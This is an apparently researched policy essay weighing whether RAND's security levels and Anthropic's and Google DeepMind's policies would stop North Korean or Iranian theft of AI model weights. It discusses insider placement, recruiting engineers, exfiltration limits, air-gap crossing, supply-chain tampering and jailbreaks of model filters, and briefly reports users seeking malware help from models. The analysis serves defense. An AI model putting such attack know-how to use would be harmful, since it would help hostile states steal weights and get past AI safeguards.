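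At SL4 the company has four layers, so the same insider would still leave three for the team to break. If the team had a one-in-five chance of breaking each remaining layer, it would have a 20 percent chance of reaching the weights at SL3 and a 0.8 percent chance at SL4. These odds are only illustrative and assume that one flaw doesn't open several layers at once, but they show why extra layers are so valuable against an attacker who starts inside.

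SL4 strengthens most of the measures that the worker would meet:

| Obstacle | SL3 | What SL4 adds |
|---|---|---|
| Screening and monitoring staff | Background checks, and regular screening of people with access | A programme of US government standard, some monitoring of employees and, if possible, help from counterintelligence agencies |
| Taking data out | Limits on some interfaces | A hardware limit on all connections together, for example 5 percent of the weights a year |
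| Changing the code that guards the weights | Approval by two people | A delay of at least 24 hours so that others can object |
| Entering the protected area | Two locked doors or staffed checkpoints | No individual or pair can enter without further approval, and no phones or laptops |
| Hiding the evidence | Manual and automatic monitoring | Logs that the hardware prevents anyone from editing |
| Independent layers | Two | Four |
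| Security team | At least two dozen people or 5 percent of staff, whichever is larger | About 100 people or more |
| Team members with experience of state-level attackers | At least one | At least ten |

The hardware limit is probably the most useful addition. SL4's limit of 5 percent a year is looser than the 1 percent in RAND's SL3 example, but it covers every network connection out of the protected area. The company can enforce it with something as simple as a cable of limited capacity, and a hacker with full control of the software still can't exceed that capacity. SL4 also keeps all of SL3's measures, so the stricter limit would still apply where the company uses it.

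If an attacker removed 5 percent of a 1-terabyte model each year, stealing the whole model would take 20 years. At the same speed, stealing the 4-bit version would take five years. If a tenth of the full file is enough, the theft would take two years. RAND says the threshold needs more research, and a company might well decide that two years is too short.

Another SL4 measure, confidential computing, is meant to keep the weights encrypted except inside a protected part of the chip that runs only approved code. This would prevent a planted worker or a hacker with an administrator's password from reading them in the server's ordinary memory. The experts overwhelmingly supported the measure, although in mid-2024 it wasn't yet ready for wide use on AI chips. Nevo warned Rodriguez and Harris against treating it as a complete solution. For instance, it doesn't stop someone from reconstructing a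 model from its answers.

The delay on code changes and the rule for entering the protected area also help against two insiders who work together. At SL3, two placed workers could approve a change in the middle of the night. At SL4, their colleagues would have a day to notice it, though the delay helps only if someone checks the changes.

One SL3 measure partly addresses the concern about combined attacks. RAND expects the company to hire an elite outside team to attack it, pay for complicated attacks, and give the team employee credentials and access to the system's design and code. This imitates a hacker group with an insider quite well, so a company that repeatedly passed such a test would have some evidence that it could resist a state-backed insider too. But SL3 testers need only imitate OC3 attackers, while SL4 testers must have a record of dealing with capable foreign intelligence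 services.

### The engineer Iran might recruit

For Iran, the more likely danger is that the state recruits an engineer who already has a real job. This falls under bribery or extortion, each of which scores 4 for both OC3 and OC4. SL3 therefore includes defences against Iran's most plausible human route, but North Korea's route exceeds the non-state capabilities on which SL3 is based.

RAND thinks such recruitment is easier than most people expect. The recruiter can hide the state's involvement and invent a purpose that suits the employee. If the employee thinks AI companies are too secretive, for example, the recruiter might pose as a journalist who wants to report on a model's abilities. An Iranian officer could use this approach on an engineer of any nationality, and would reveal very little if the engineer refused.

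Nevo described to Rodriguez and Harris how a recruiter may begin by asking an employee for small favours that seem harmless. Once the employee has broken a few rules, the recruiter can reveal who is asking and threaten to report the violations. SL3's training and reporting programme could interrupt this early, especially if employees feel able to report minor mistakes.

Since identity checks would do little here, the company would have to rely mainly on the restricted interfaces, the limits on output and colleagues who notice a change. An engineer who acts alone should find SL3 very hard to beat. With technical help from Iranian hackers, the engineer would have the combination of access and resources that makes North Korea's workers worrying. Iran has shown less of the skill needed to give such help, so the risk is probably smaller.

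### The experts who thought SL3 was enough

RAND's experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2. They differed over the details of SL3, which some wanted slightly stricter and others slightly looser. They disagreed much more about SL4 and SL5. Opinions ranged from the view that the SL3 benchmark was sufficient against every attacker, including the strongest states, to the claim that no system could ever be a significant hurdle to OC5.

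RAND doesn't give the reasoning of the people who favoured SL3, but there is a good case for their view. Of the 38 scores, 32 rise by at most one point between OC3 and OC4. A limit on output works the same way whether a criminal or a state controls the account. The higher levels also slow research, restrict collaboration and change the way a company works. The experts argued most about the SL4 and SL5 measures that are most disruptive in these ways.

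The known breaches that Nevo cites against trusting standard industry practice don't settle whether SL3 would stop North Korea or Iran. RAND puts industry best practice at SL2, and a breach of a company at that level shows little about a company at SL3, which would have restricted interfaces and a serious insider-threat programme.

Breaches of American intelligence agencies are a better test, since those agencies invested heavily in security and still lost secrets. But they had to let many people read their documents. An AI company has a defence that the agencies don't, because it can let people use a model without letting them read its weights.

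A more serious objection to relying on SL3 is that an attacker with many zero-days could quickly get through its two layers. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that several layers work well against an attacker with one or two zero-days, but that an attacker with 50 or 100 is a very big challenge. This objection is strong for a state like China, which has early access to new flaws. It is weaker for North Korea, which has few known zero-days, and weaker still for Iran, which has none in the cases here. For these two states, the case for going beyond SL3 depends more on insiders than on zero-days.

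The claim that nothing can seriously hinder OC5 is less relevant here because OC5 covers top-priority operations by the most capable states. Even if the claim is true, a company can still have good reason to stop standard operations by North Korea and Iran.

The experts also disagreed about measures that matter greatly against a placed worker. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. RAND's suggested limits of 100, 50 and 20 people are mostly looser than the stricter group wanted. Some experts considered output limits incredibly useful and easy to work with, while others considered them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work. If the sceptics are right that output limits are ineffective, the long theft times calculated above are too optimistic.

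The view that SL3 is enough is therefore more convincing for Iran than for North Korea. A company that fully met SL3 would probably stop the methods Iran is known to use and most of North Korea's mass campaigns. It should also stop a placed worker who acted alone. SL3 is least dependable against a worker whom North Korea's hackers actively support, because that attacker would start with an insider's access and could draw on skills and people that no ordinary insider has.

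## Which attackers do AI companies and governments plan to stop?

Twelve AI companies, including OpenAI, had published safety policies by August 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. These policies list dangerous abilities that a model might gain and the precautions the company will take if it does. The precautions include security for the weights, so a policy can show which thieves the company plans to stop.

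Anthropic and Google DeepMind both link their security aims to RAND's levels, so their aims are fairly easy to compare with the likely tiers of North Korea and Iran. A company's actual security may fall short of its stated aim or exceed it.

### How a biological threshold triggers security

Anthropic describes its original policy as a set of if-then commitments. If a model passes a certain level of ability, such as biological knowledge that could help someone make a weapon, the company must introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft.

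Under the May 2025 version, Anthropic had to make the case that a new model was still far enough below each threshold. If it couldn't, it had to adopt protections it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). One half makes the model harder to misuse through Anthropic's products, and the other half protects the weights. Anthropic then had to check that the weights were "highly protected against non-state attackers" and test the model again to confirm it didn't need stronger safeguards.

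Anthropic's ASL-3 is a different standard from RAND's SL3. The two have similar aims, but a company could meet one without meeting the other.

Anthropic first used ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company's previous model did not need these protections, but Anthropic had prepared them because its next models were increasingly likely to reach the threshold.

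### Which attackers ASL-3 leaves out

Anthropic designed ASL-3 security to stop activist hackers, criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, its own employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. It left out state programmes that specifically target the company, along with about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources and can build new attacks from zero-days.

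ASL-3 therefore covers some North Korean and Iranian attacks but not others. It should stop attacks like North Korea's untargeted tampering with Axios and Iran's password spraying. It does not cover a months-long operation against one Anthropic engineer, like the one that got North Korea into Bybit's supplier, or an Iranian operation designed for Anthropic.

The standard also became narrower for insiders. It first excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Since version 2.2 of May 2025, Anthropic (2026) has excluded all state-compromised insiders, as well as sophisticated insiders who work for themselves. The two states' most worrying routes past SL3 are a worker whom North Korea places at the company and an engineer whom Iran recruits, and both would presumably count as state-compromised.

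Two of Anthropic's reasons for the change concerned biological weapons. It thought the main danger was large numbers of people getting an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a trick that reliably defeats the model's safeguards) than through theft. It also thought few employees could steal the model, so covering them would not change the risk much.

The first reason is sound if the worry is thousands of amateurs. It is weaker if one government steals the model for its own weapons scientists, because a single thief is then enough. Anthropic addressed that case separately, saying it expected further testing to confirm that a model at this level would add little to what a state could already do.

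The second reason depends on who the few employees are. An ordinary researcher is unlikely to steal a model, but a state that places or recruits someone chooses that person to steal it.

ASL-3 may still stop some attacks that it doesn't formally cover. In October 2024, Anthropic published a list of planned controls, which it described as non-binding. Several would hinder methods that North Korea is known to use:

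| Planned control | Method it would hinder |
|---|---|
| Scanning every outside software package before anyone can download it | Tampered packages such as Axios and Mastra |
| Letting employees' computers run only approved programs | Malware in fake job interviews |
| Research tools that give no direct access to the weights | A placed worker who copies files |
| Temporary access to the weights, with another employee's approval | Stolen passwords and lone insiders |
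| Fake model weights that raise an alarm when someone opens them | An intruder who searches the network |

None of these controls depends on identifying the attacker. A company with all of them could stop a careless North Korean operation, even though it never planned to defend against careful ones.

### From state programmes to well-resourced teams

In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could "substantially uplift the development capabilities of moderately resourced state programs" working on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Models that reached it would need safeguards beyond ASL-3. Anthropic did not name North Korea or Iran in the threshold, but either country might run a programme that fits this description.

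Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026 and replaced this threshold. The current version, 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defines CB-1 as significantly helping people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a known type of weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. CB-2 is about new weapons, and its wording has changed once.

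| Version | Whom the model would help | How much it would help | Scale of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 (2.1) | Moderately resourced state programmes | Substantially | Not part of the summary wording |
| February 2026 (3.0), CB-2 | Threat actors such as moderately resourced teams with expert support | Significantly | Far beyond COVID-19 |
| May 2026 (3.3) onwards, CB-2 | A well-resourced team | Enough to replace a world-leading specialist | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

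A footnote to the current version describes a well-resourced team as, for example, one with millions of dollars and support from people with recent doctorates from the world's top programmes. With the model, this team could design, test, produce and spread a new agent without having to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists, as it otherwise would.

Anthropic considers the May 2026 change a clarification, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry on a website that tracks companies' policies. However, it seems to change what the threshold requires. The required scale of harm fell, which makes the threshold easier to reach, but the model must now be able to replace a specialist, which is probably harder than giving significant help. A model that halved the time a weapons team needed, but still left it dependent on its one great expert, could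 meet the February definition but not the May one.

A government programme that already has competent scientists may want a model to speed up their work. The March 2025 threshold would have covered that help if it was substantial, but the present CB-2 covers it only if the model can also do the work of the scarce expert. CB-2 is still relevant to states, because a model that could replace a specialist for a private team with a few million dollars could do the same for a government with as much money.

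### What Anthropic promises and what it recommends

The current policy sets out Anthropic's own plans beside its advice for the whole industry, and the two differ most at CB-2.

At CB-1, Anthropic will keep or improve its ASL-3 protections. It advises the industry to ensure that stolen weights do not make individuals and small teams significantly more dangerous. It thinks this will require precautions against opportunistic theft. Anthropic expects to follow this advice itself but does not guarantee it.

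Anthropic's advice for CB-2 is much more demanding. Even well-resourced attackers should be unlikely to cause a catastrophe with stolen weights, which Anthropic thinks would probably require security "roughly in line with RAND SL4". Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses, study the most worrying ways to make such weapons, and share policy ideas with governments. It doesn't promise SL4, and at this threshold it doesn't say it expects to follow its own advice.

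*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, likewise treats ASL-3 as the level Anthropic has promised for both thresholds, whatever its competitors do. This is a minimum, and the company may well go further. But in 2025 Anthropic would have had to go beyond ASL-3 for a model that substantially helped state weapons programmes, and that stronger security is now only a recommendation.

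Under the advice on CB-2, how much security a company needs also depends on the strongest plausible attackers who are not subject to a credible system for enforcing the industry-wide rules. If the United States and China agreed on such a system and kept to it, neither would need to plan for the other's thieves, and the strongest remaining attackers might well include North Korea and Iran. SL4 would be suitable in that case. Without an agreement, a company would have to plan for China and Russia too.

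Anthropic also gives SL4 as the approximate level for a third threshold, at which AI systems could replace or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams. Its aim at that threshold is to make sure that theft doesn't help anyone, including groups "backed by top-tier states", cause a catastrophe. RAND's definition of SL4 doesn't include that much protection against a top-tier state that makes the theft a priority.

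### Google DeepMind and government rules

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) follows the same general method. It identifies critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards, and links precautions to them. Version 3.1, published on 17 April 2026, also introduced tracked capability levels (Google DeepMind, 2025, a note updated for the new version). At these levels, the company must assess and reduce a risk once it becomes significant, before the model reaches a critical level.

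The same version raised the security standard for misuse risks to a new "Security Level 2+", which adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state actors to RAND's SL2, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a summary in a newsletter about AI risk. Those are roughly the attackers in OC3, so the new standard probably falls between SL2 and SL3. It doesn't seem to cover a targeted operation by a state, though the measures against insiders would also hinder a worker whom a state had placed inside the company.

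Google DeepMind recommends particularly high security for models that could automate AI research, as ConductAtlas notes. So both companies want stronger protection for a model that could speed up AI development than for one that could help an amateur make a known weapon. This makes sense because a thief could use a model that speeds up AI development to build better models. But it also means that a state interested only in weapons may face the weaker standard.

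Governments have mostly let companies choose which attackers to plan for. Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI law, agree to state which attackers their security is meant to stop. These must include non-state outsiders, insiders and any other attackers the company expects. A company that signs would therefore have to plan for a North Korean operation only if it expects one.

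In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives an early outline of a proposed US law that would make companies assess their security before they train or internally deploy a new frontier model. Regulators could block models whose risks they found unacceptable, so they would in effect decide which attackers a company had to be ready for.

The table shows where a targeted North Korean or Iranian operation falls under each text.

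| Text | Attackers it aims to stop | Targeted North Korean or Iranian operation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard (May 2025) | Non-state attackers, ordinary insiders, untargeted state campaigns | Outside |
| Anthropic's own plan for CB-1 and CB-2 (July 2026) | At least those in ASL-3 | Outside the promised minimum |
| Anthropic's advice for CB-1 | Individuals, small teams and opportunistic thieves | Outside |
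| Anthropic's advice for CB-2 | Well-resourced attackers outside a credible safety regime | Inside |
| Anthropic's advice for automated research | Everyone, including groups with the backing of top-tier states | Inside |
| Google DeepMind's Security Level 2+ (April 2026) | Insiders and well-resourced non-state actors | Probably outside |
| EU Code of Practice | Non-state outsiders, insiders and other expected attackers | Unclear, because it depends on whom the company expects |

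### Does this leave a gap?

A model that replaces rare expertise is most useful to someone who lacks only that expertise. The strongest states already employ leading scientists, and most criminals have no laboratory, no safe place to work and no use for a weapon that could start a pandemic. A government with money and laboratories but too few top specialists could gain the most from stealing such a model. If that government also has good hackers, security aimed at non-state attackers is weakest against it.

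North Korea and Iran fit the second half of this argument. North Korea's better operations probably belong in OC4, and Iran's best teams may reach it. Either state could also afford the team in Anthropic's footnote, and North Korea stole $1.5 billion from Bybit alone. It is much harder to judge how much a model would add to their weapons work, because that depends on what their scientists already know, which governments have good reason to hide.

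The argument is strongest at CB-2. Anthropic's definition describes the kind of help that such a government would lack, and the company recommends SL4 for this situation. By the same logic, its earlier threshold required more than ASL-3 for a model that would help state programmes. There is little disagreement about the danger, so the dispute is about whether one company should have to pay for the protection on its own.

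The case is weaker at CB-1, because the definition concerns amateurs and a state can hire people with science degrees. But *CB Threat Models*, a summary of Anthropic's assessment of its Claude Mythos Preview model, reports that the model had probably crossed CB-1 and could save even experts substantial time. Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk in this category "very low but not negligible". A North Korean or Iranian weapons programme might therefore benefit somewhat from a model that Anthropic protects mainly against criminals.

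A state could also sell its copy of the weights, give it to an allied armed group or lose it to another hacker. The amateurs CB-1 covers would then have an unguarded model without stealing it themselves. Anthropic thought they were more likely to get this access through a jailbreak. That may be right, but Anthropic can't recall stolen weights the way it can fix a jailbreak.

The best objection to the gap argument is that a state may not need to steal the model. It could open accounts under false names and look for a way around the filters. If that works well enough, extra security for the weights does little to keep the knowledge from the state.

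This objection weakens as the filters improve. On 6 October 2026 Anthropic completed an automated system that searches for jailbreaks in its chemical and biological filters. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) says this work could eventually help the company stay ahead of state-sponsored attackers with large teams. Anthropic hopes to stop states from misusing its products, but its standard for protecting against theft excludes their targeted operations. If the products become hard to misuse, a state that wants the model's help will have more reason to steal the weights.

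A second objection is that governments are easier to deter than terrorists. A pandemic could reach the attacker's own population, and other states might retaliate. These risks probably make North Korea and Iran less likely to release a biological weapon. But they could still build one as a threat, and the same risks don't apply to other uses of stolen weights, such as finding software flaws to exploit in the next theft.

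How serious this gap is depends on the model. Leaving out targeted state theft is a defensible risk for a model that only helps amateurs, but for one that can replace a leading weapons scientist, it would mean not planning for some of the attackers who matter most.

### Why the companies stop where they do

Anthropic gives competition as the main reason for separating its promises from its advice. If one developer paused to build stronger protections while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. The careful developer would fall behind and could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

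Theft creates a further version of this problem, because a thief can choose the easiest target. Suppose three companies have equally capable models and a state tries to steal from each, with an independent 20 percent chance of success each time. The state has a 49 percent chance of getting at least one model. If one company makes theft impossible, that chance falls only to 36 percent. That company would pay the full cost of its security for a modest reduction in the overall risk.

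These numbers assume that the models are interchangeable. If only the secure company's model has reached CB-2, its security keeps the thief from getting that ability at all until another company catches up. According to Amodei, leading American companies are often only a few months apart, so this protection may not last long, but it would still give governments some time to prepare.

A lead of only a few months is also why companies worry about speed. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, partly to better protect its weights. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety work* reports that Amodei called this a substantial delay. If a company leads its nearest rival by three months, six weeks is half of its lead. But the decision shows that a leading company can slow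 down for security without waiting for its competitors to agree.

Cost is a related problem. RAND warned in 2024 that adequate security would take investment "well beyond what the default trajectory appears to be". Customers can't easily see how well a company protects its weights, so they are unlikely to pay more for better protection. If a stolen model were used to build weapons, most of the victims would not be the company's customers.

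Anthropic also points to the limits of what a private company can do. When it announced version 3 of its policy, it noted RAND's view that the strongest protection is not currently possible and will need help from the national security community. RAND was writing about SL5, so this is a good reason not to promise SL5 but a much weaker reason to stop below SL4, the level that matters most for North Korea and Iran.

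Anthropic has promised to do more in some situations. If it clearly leads with a model that can automate AI research, it will delay development until it can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk. It will also delay if all its competitors with such models have strong safety measures and Anthropic doesn't yet match them. A model that reached CB-2 without being able to automate research would trigger neither promise, even though Anthropic recommends about the same level of security for both kinds of model.

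### How secure are the companies now?

Most of the public evidence about current security comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic says it has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and will move more of its research into similar environments. It is also replacing outside software with its own, with help from Claude. This would reduce the danger from North Korea's most successful method against software companies, which is tampering with the libraries they download.

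The company also says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its systems. Mathur reports that Amodei thinks AI tools are finding flaws on this scale across the industry. Fixing that many flaws surely makes the systems safer, but it also means they had that many to fix, and the figure doesn't show how many remain or how many would have helped a thief reach the weights.

Outside estimates are less favorable but imprecise. According to the summary of a talk called *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, most AI companies are only at SL2 or SL3, and reaching SL5 could take five years. Staff at the forum hosting the talk generated the summary automatically, and it doesn't explain how the speaker arrived at the range. RAND puts industry best practice at SL2, so the estimate is plausible. If the estimate is right, a typical company would struggle to stop a strong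 criminal group, let alone a North Korean team with an insider.

A dispute over Anthropic's own standard shows how hard it is for outsiders to check such claims. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that weights are only as safe as the cloud companies that store them. Anthropic had promised to withstand corporate espionage teams, which should include teams at those cloud companies. The critique concludes that Anthropic probably couldn't withstand them, because staff at a cloud provider may be able to reach the machines that hold the weights.

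Jason Clinton, a senior security official at Anthropic, replied briefly that the May 2025 change, which excluded sophisticated insiders, addressed the concern. On that reading, executives at a cloud provider may count as sophisticated insiders of Anthropic. His answer may settle whether Anthropic broke its promise, but it doesn't make the weights any safer. North Korea has already broken into an IT services company through one of that company's infrastructure engineers, so it could realistically reach the weights through a cloud provider's staff.

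In some recent incidents, people did not steal models but used them in ways the company should have prevented. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on the platforms where outside workers rate and correct its models' answers. About 50,000 people had this access and generated around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which cites a disclosure by the company. Outside vendors had vetted the workers, but many of those vendors could not have screened out even the amateurs CB-1 describes.

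This opening suited North Korea's IT workers well, but it is not known whether any of them used it. A worker who did could have asked questions that the filters applied to ordinary customers would block, although the model itself might still have refused to answer.

The reported unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview through a contractor in April 2026 also involved access to a model. Someone with this kind of access has no copy to run once the company closes the account. Neither incident is therefore evidence that anyone took weights from Anthropic.

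Both cases bear indirectly on the security of the weights, because the access ran through contractors, whom the company knew less well than its own employees. This weakness would be much more serious if a contractor's account could reach the servers that store the weights. A state that is good at getting people hired under false names would be among the first to look for such an account.

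## Is protection against standard state operations enough, or is the top level needed?

SL4 should protect against North Korea's better operations and Iran's best teams, though Iran's may not reach the level of standard state operations (OC4). RAND meant SL5 for the top-priority operations of the strongest states (OC5). Against North Korea or Iran, SL5 would be worth its much higher cost only if one of them could do considerably better than a standard operation.

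### What SL5 adds

A company at SL5 keeps all of SL4's measures and moves the weights to a network with no outside connection. Only production models may stay connected, because they have to serve customers. According to Nevo and colleagues, staff would do all other work with the weights in person, never alone, and behind several armed guards. They would inspect the equipment about once a week for drill holes, replaced cables and hidden devices. The company would have to remove or physically disable the machines' cameras, Wi-Fi modules and USB ports, because an attacker who controls the software could turn them back on.

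The company would also write its own software or get it from an extremely reliable source, such as the national security community. This would block attacks like those on Axios and Mastra.

Some of these measures would make work much harder. If staff lose an encryption key, they permanently lose the data it protects, because SL5 allows no recovery system. If a production system fails, engineers are not allowed to plug in an outside device to find the fault.

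SL5 also requires eight independent layers of security, compared with four at SL4. The table uses invented odds to show how much the extra layers would help, assuming that no single flaw lets an attacker through two layers.

| Attacker's chance of breaking each layer | Chance of breaking all four (SL4) | Chance of breaking all eight (SL5) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 0.16 percent | 0.0003 percent |
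| 50 percent | 6 percent | 0.4 percent |
| 80 percent | 41 percent | 17 percent |

Four layers are already so strong against a mediocre attacker that adding four more makes little difference, but an excellent attacker may get through all eight. This helps explain why RAND makes such modest claims about SL5.

### Which attacks improve between OC4 and OC5

Of RAND's 38 feasibility scores, 14 are the same for OC4 and OC5, 18 rise by one point, and six, listed in the table, rise by two. Three of those six (evasion of physical access control, candidate placement and organisational leverage) also rise by two points from OC3 to OC4.

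| Attack vector | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|
| Digital access to air-gapped networks (those with no outside connection) | 2 | 4 |
| Armed break-in | 2 | 4 |
| Evasion of physical access control | 3 | 5 |
| Candidate placement | 3 | 5 |
| Organisational leverage | 3 | 5 |
| Access that the company itself approves | 3 | 5 |

Almost all of these depend on people or buildings. Even crossing an air gap often requires someone to carry a device in, as the mechanic did for Stuxnet. OC4 attackers have less room to improve at ordinary hacking, since they already score 5 on nine vectors, including social engineering and individual zero-days.

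North Korea has a strong record in only one of the six, candidate placement, and there is no clear case of Iran using any of them. If North Korea mounted a better than standard operation, it would therefore most plausibly use people it had placed inside the company.

SL5's central measure is an isolated network. RAND estimates that a standard state operation has a 20 to 40 percent chance of crossing a real air gap, and it gives OC3 attackers the same score. Isolation would therefore be a serious obstacle to North Korea and Iran even at a company that adopted nothing else from SL5.

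### The draft standard of March 2026

In 2024, RAND thought SL5 was not yet possible and that the necessary measures might take about five years to develop and install. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort founded in March 2025, wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the task force's first draft of the standard, and covers only the measures that take years to arrange, such as buildings and chips. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the task force's participants include decision-makers from AI companies, data centre operators and chip providers.

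The draft describes an isolated network with even more isolated "weight enclaves" inside it. Researchers and AI systems can write code and run experiments in the outer part. The enclaves contain the machines that work directly with the weights. They run only code that has passed testing and been cryptographically signed, and nobody may program interactively in them. A physical limit on outgoing data should keep the weights inside even if the other defences fail.

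These rules could make it much harder to train a model at several sites, because the sites have to exchange large amounts of data. Each enclave must fit inside one facility, and any transfer above the data limit has to travel on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues concede that distributed training may be infeasible under this rule. They speculate that sites could instead synchronise once a day by exchanging drives.

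Hardware is another obstacle, because the chips would have to protect the weights even from someone who controlled the server around them or attacked the chip itself. Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the server's main processor for part of this protection, and makers of commercial chips do not claim that their chips withstand physical attacks. New security features take years to design, so a company that wants them in 2028 has to persuade its suppliers well before then.

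Personnel vetting is the least settled part of the draft. It proposes five tiers of staff with increasingly thorough vetting, up to interviews with the person and their references. But Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether a private company can vet people well enough against OC5 without the government's help. This matters more against North Korea than against most states, because North Korea's greatest strength is getting people hired. The draft partly compensates by requiring two authorised people to be present in protected areas and two to approve critical operations on the weights.

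### Could either state put everything into one operation?

North Korea could probably find the 1,000 people for an OC5 operation, since even the lower estimate of its cyber workforce is about 12,000. It also stole more than enough cryptocurrency in 2024 and 2025 to cover the budget of up to $1 billion. The size of Iran's units is unclear. Its government could presumably raise $1 billion over several years if it put stealing a model ahead of weapons or repairs, but that would be surprising during a war.

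OC5's secret expertise is harder to get. Nevo and colleagues cite an earlier RAND finding that the median zero-day stays unknown to outsiders for five years after an exploit developer finds it. A state that has searched for flaws for a decade may therefore have many that still work. One that starts today can't catch up just by hiring more people, because adding average hackers doesn't make its best ones any better.

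More people would still help with some of the work, such as looking for forgotten copies of the weights, studying employees and preparing applicants for sensitive jobs. A North Korean operation of this kind would probably fall between OC4 and OC5. It would be a much larger version of what the country already does well, but would lack the secret methods of the strongest states.

The best reason to doubt this conclusion is North Korea's nuclear programme, which shows that the country can pursue one difficult technical goal for decades despite sanctions. The country might also have spent years building a secret hacking team with no publicly known attacks. But an AI model loses much of its value as better ones appear, so a state that wanted to steal one would have to use the skills it already had, unless it had started preparing long before.

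### What repeated attempts would do

A state could also launch one standard operation after another. RAND says SL4 can "likely" stop "most" standard operations, but doesn't give a percentage. The table uses invented figures to show how the risk would grow with repeated attempts if each were independent.

| Number of attempts | SL4 stops 90 percent | SL4 stops 95 percent | SL4 stops 99 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
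| 1 | 10 percent | 5 percent | 1 percent |
| 5 | 41 percent | 23 percent | 5 percent |
| 20 | 88 percent | 64 percent | 18 percent |

Each cell gives the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. If SL4 has a 95 percent chance of stopping each attempt, that chance is 23 percent over five attempts and 64 percent over 20. So an attacker who keeps trying could still steal the weights even if SL4 works as well as RAND claims.

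Real attempts are not independent, and this can make the estimate too high. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that the company's security is excellent and stops 99 percent of attempts, and a 10 percent chance that it has a hidden weakness and stops only 59 percent. On average it still stops 95 percent, but the chance of a theft in 20 attempts falls from 64 to 26 percent. Most of the danger in any single attempt comes from the possibility that the weakness exists, and if it doesn't, all 20 attempts will probably fail.

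The estimate can also be too low, because attackers learn from failure. If the chance of success started at 5 percent and rose by two percentage points with each attempt, the chance of at least one success in five attempts would be 38 percent, compared with 23 percent if it stayed at 5. Defenders also learn from the attempts they notice, so good detection can stop one operation and make the next less likely to succeed.

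The number of attempts is also unknown. North Korea can probably run far fewer standard operations than the most capable states, and it needs most of them to earn money. It could plausibly make five serious attempts on one AI company over several years. Twenty attempts would require a national project, which is even less likely from Iran, given its thinner record. The possibility of repeated attempts is a good reason to find and fix weaknesses at SL4, but it is a strong reason for SL5 only if one of these states makes model theft a lasting priority.

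### Help from outside

A state can buy some of the expertise it lacks. Nevo and colleagues report market prices between $10,000 and $2.5 million for a single zero-day, depending on the platform, and one trading company claims to have received more than 15,000 submissions in eight years. At the top price, OC4's $10 million budget would buy four. Purchased zero-days also tend to become public sooner than those that attackers find themselves.

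Some companies also sell finished tools. NSO Group, an Israeli company, had an exploit that for years let all its clients put malware on any iPhone without the owner's knowledge. So a government with few elite developers can rent very advanced tools, at least for attacking phones. This doesn't show that North Korea or Iran has bought such tools. Sanctions would probably discourage a company that operates openly from selling to either, though they might not deter a criminal broker.

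North Korea appears to have benefited from a stronger state's work at least once. The US National Security Agency reportedly discovered EternalBlue, an exploit for a flaw in Windows, years before the public knew about it. After someone leaked the exploit in 2017, the WannaCry ransomware, which the US government blames on North Korea, used it to spread around the world. But Microsoft had already released a patch, so WannaCry mostly hit computers without it. A company at SL4 should have installed the patch in time.

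Cooperation with Russia or China could fill North Korea's gap in intercepting communications. Both countries already carry its internet traffic, and a Russian veto ended the UN panel that monitored sanctions against it. This diplomatic and practical help is valuable, but it is much less than sharing exploits or access to tapped cables, and it isn't evidence that either country shares them.

A stronger state could also steal the weights and pass them on to North Korea or Iran. It would have good reasons not to, since sharing a leading model would give away part of its advantage and might expose the theft. It would lose less by sharing an older model. North Korean or Iranian hackers might also steal the weights from that state's computers, if those were less secure than the AI company's.

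In these cases, the weaker state would not have to get past the company's defences itself, so SL4 would not help once the stronger state had beaten it. SL5 would therefore give some protection against North Korea and Iran even if neither could beat SL4 on its own. How much depends on how likely the stronger state is to share its copy or lose it, and there is little basis for quantifying that likelihood.

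### What AI tools have added so far

AI models can write code, find software flaws and draft convincing messages, so they might supply skills that a state's own hackers lack. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a group of banned Korean-language accounts whose users wanted help with malware, scripts for extracting passwords from browsers, and phishing emails, often about cryptocurrency. Each account seemed to concentrate on one task, such as setting up a server or converting a browser extension.

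The activity overlapped with a campaign against South Korean diplomatic missions that the security company Trellix had described, and it was consistent with what researchers know about North Korean groups. OpenAI couldn't confirm the link independently, and it found no evidence that its models had given the users capabilities that weren't already publicly available.

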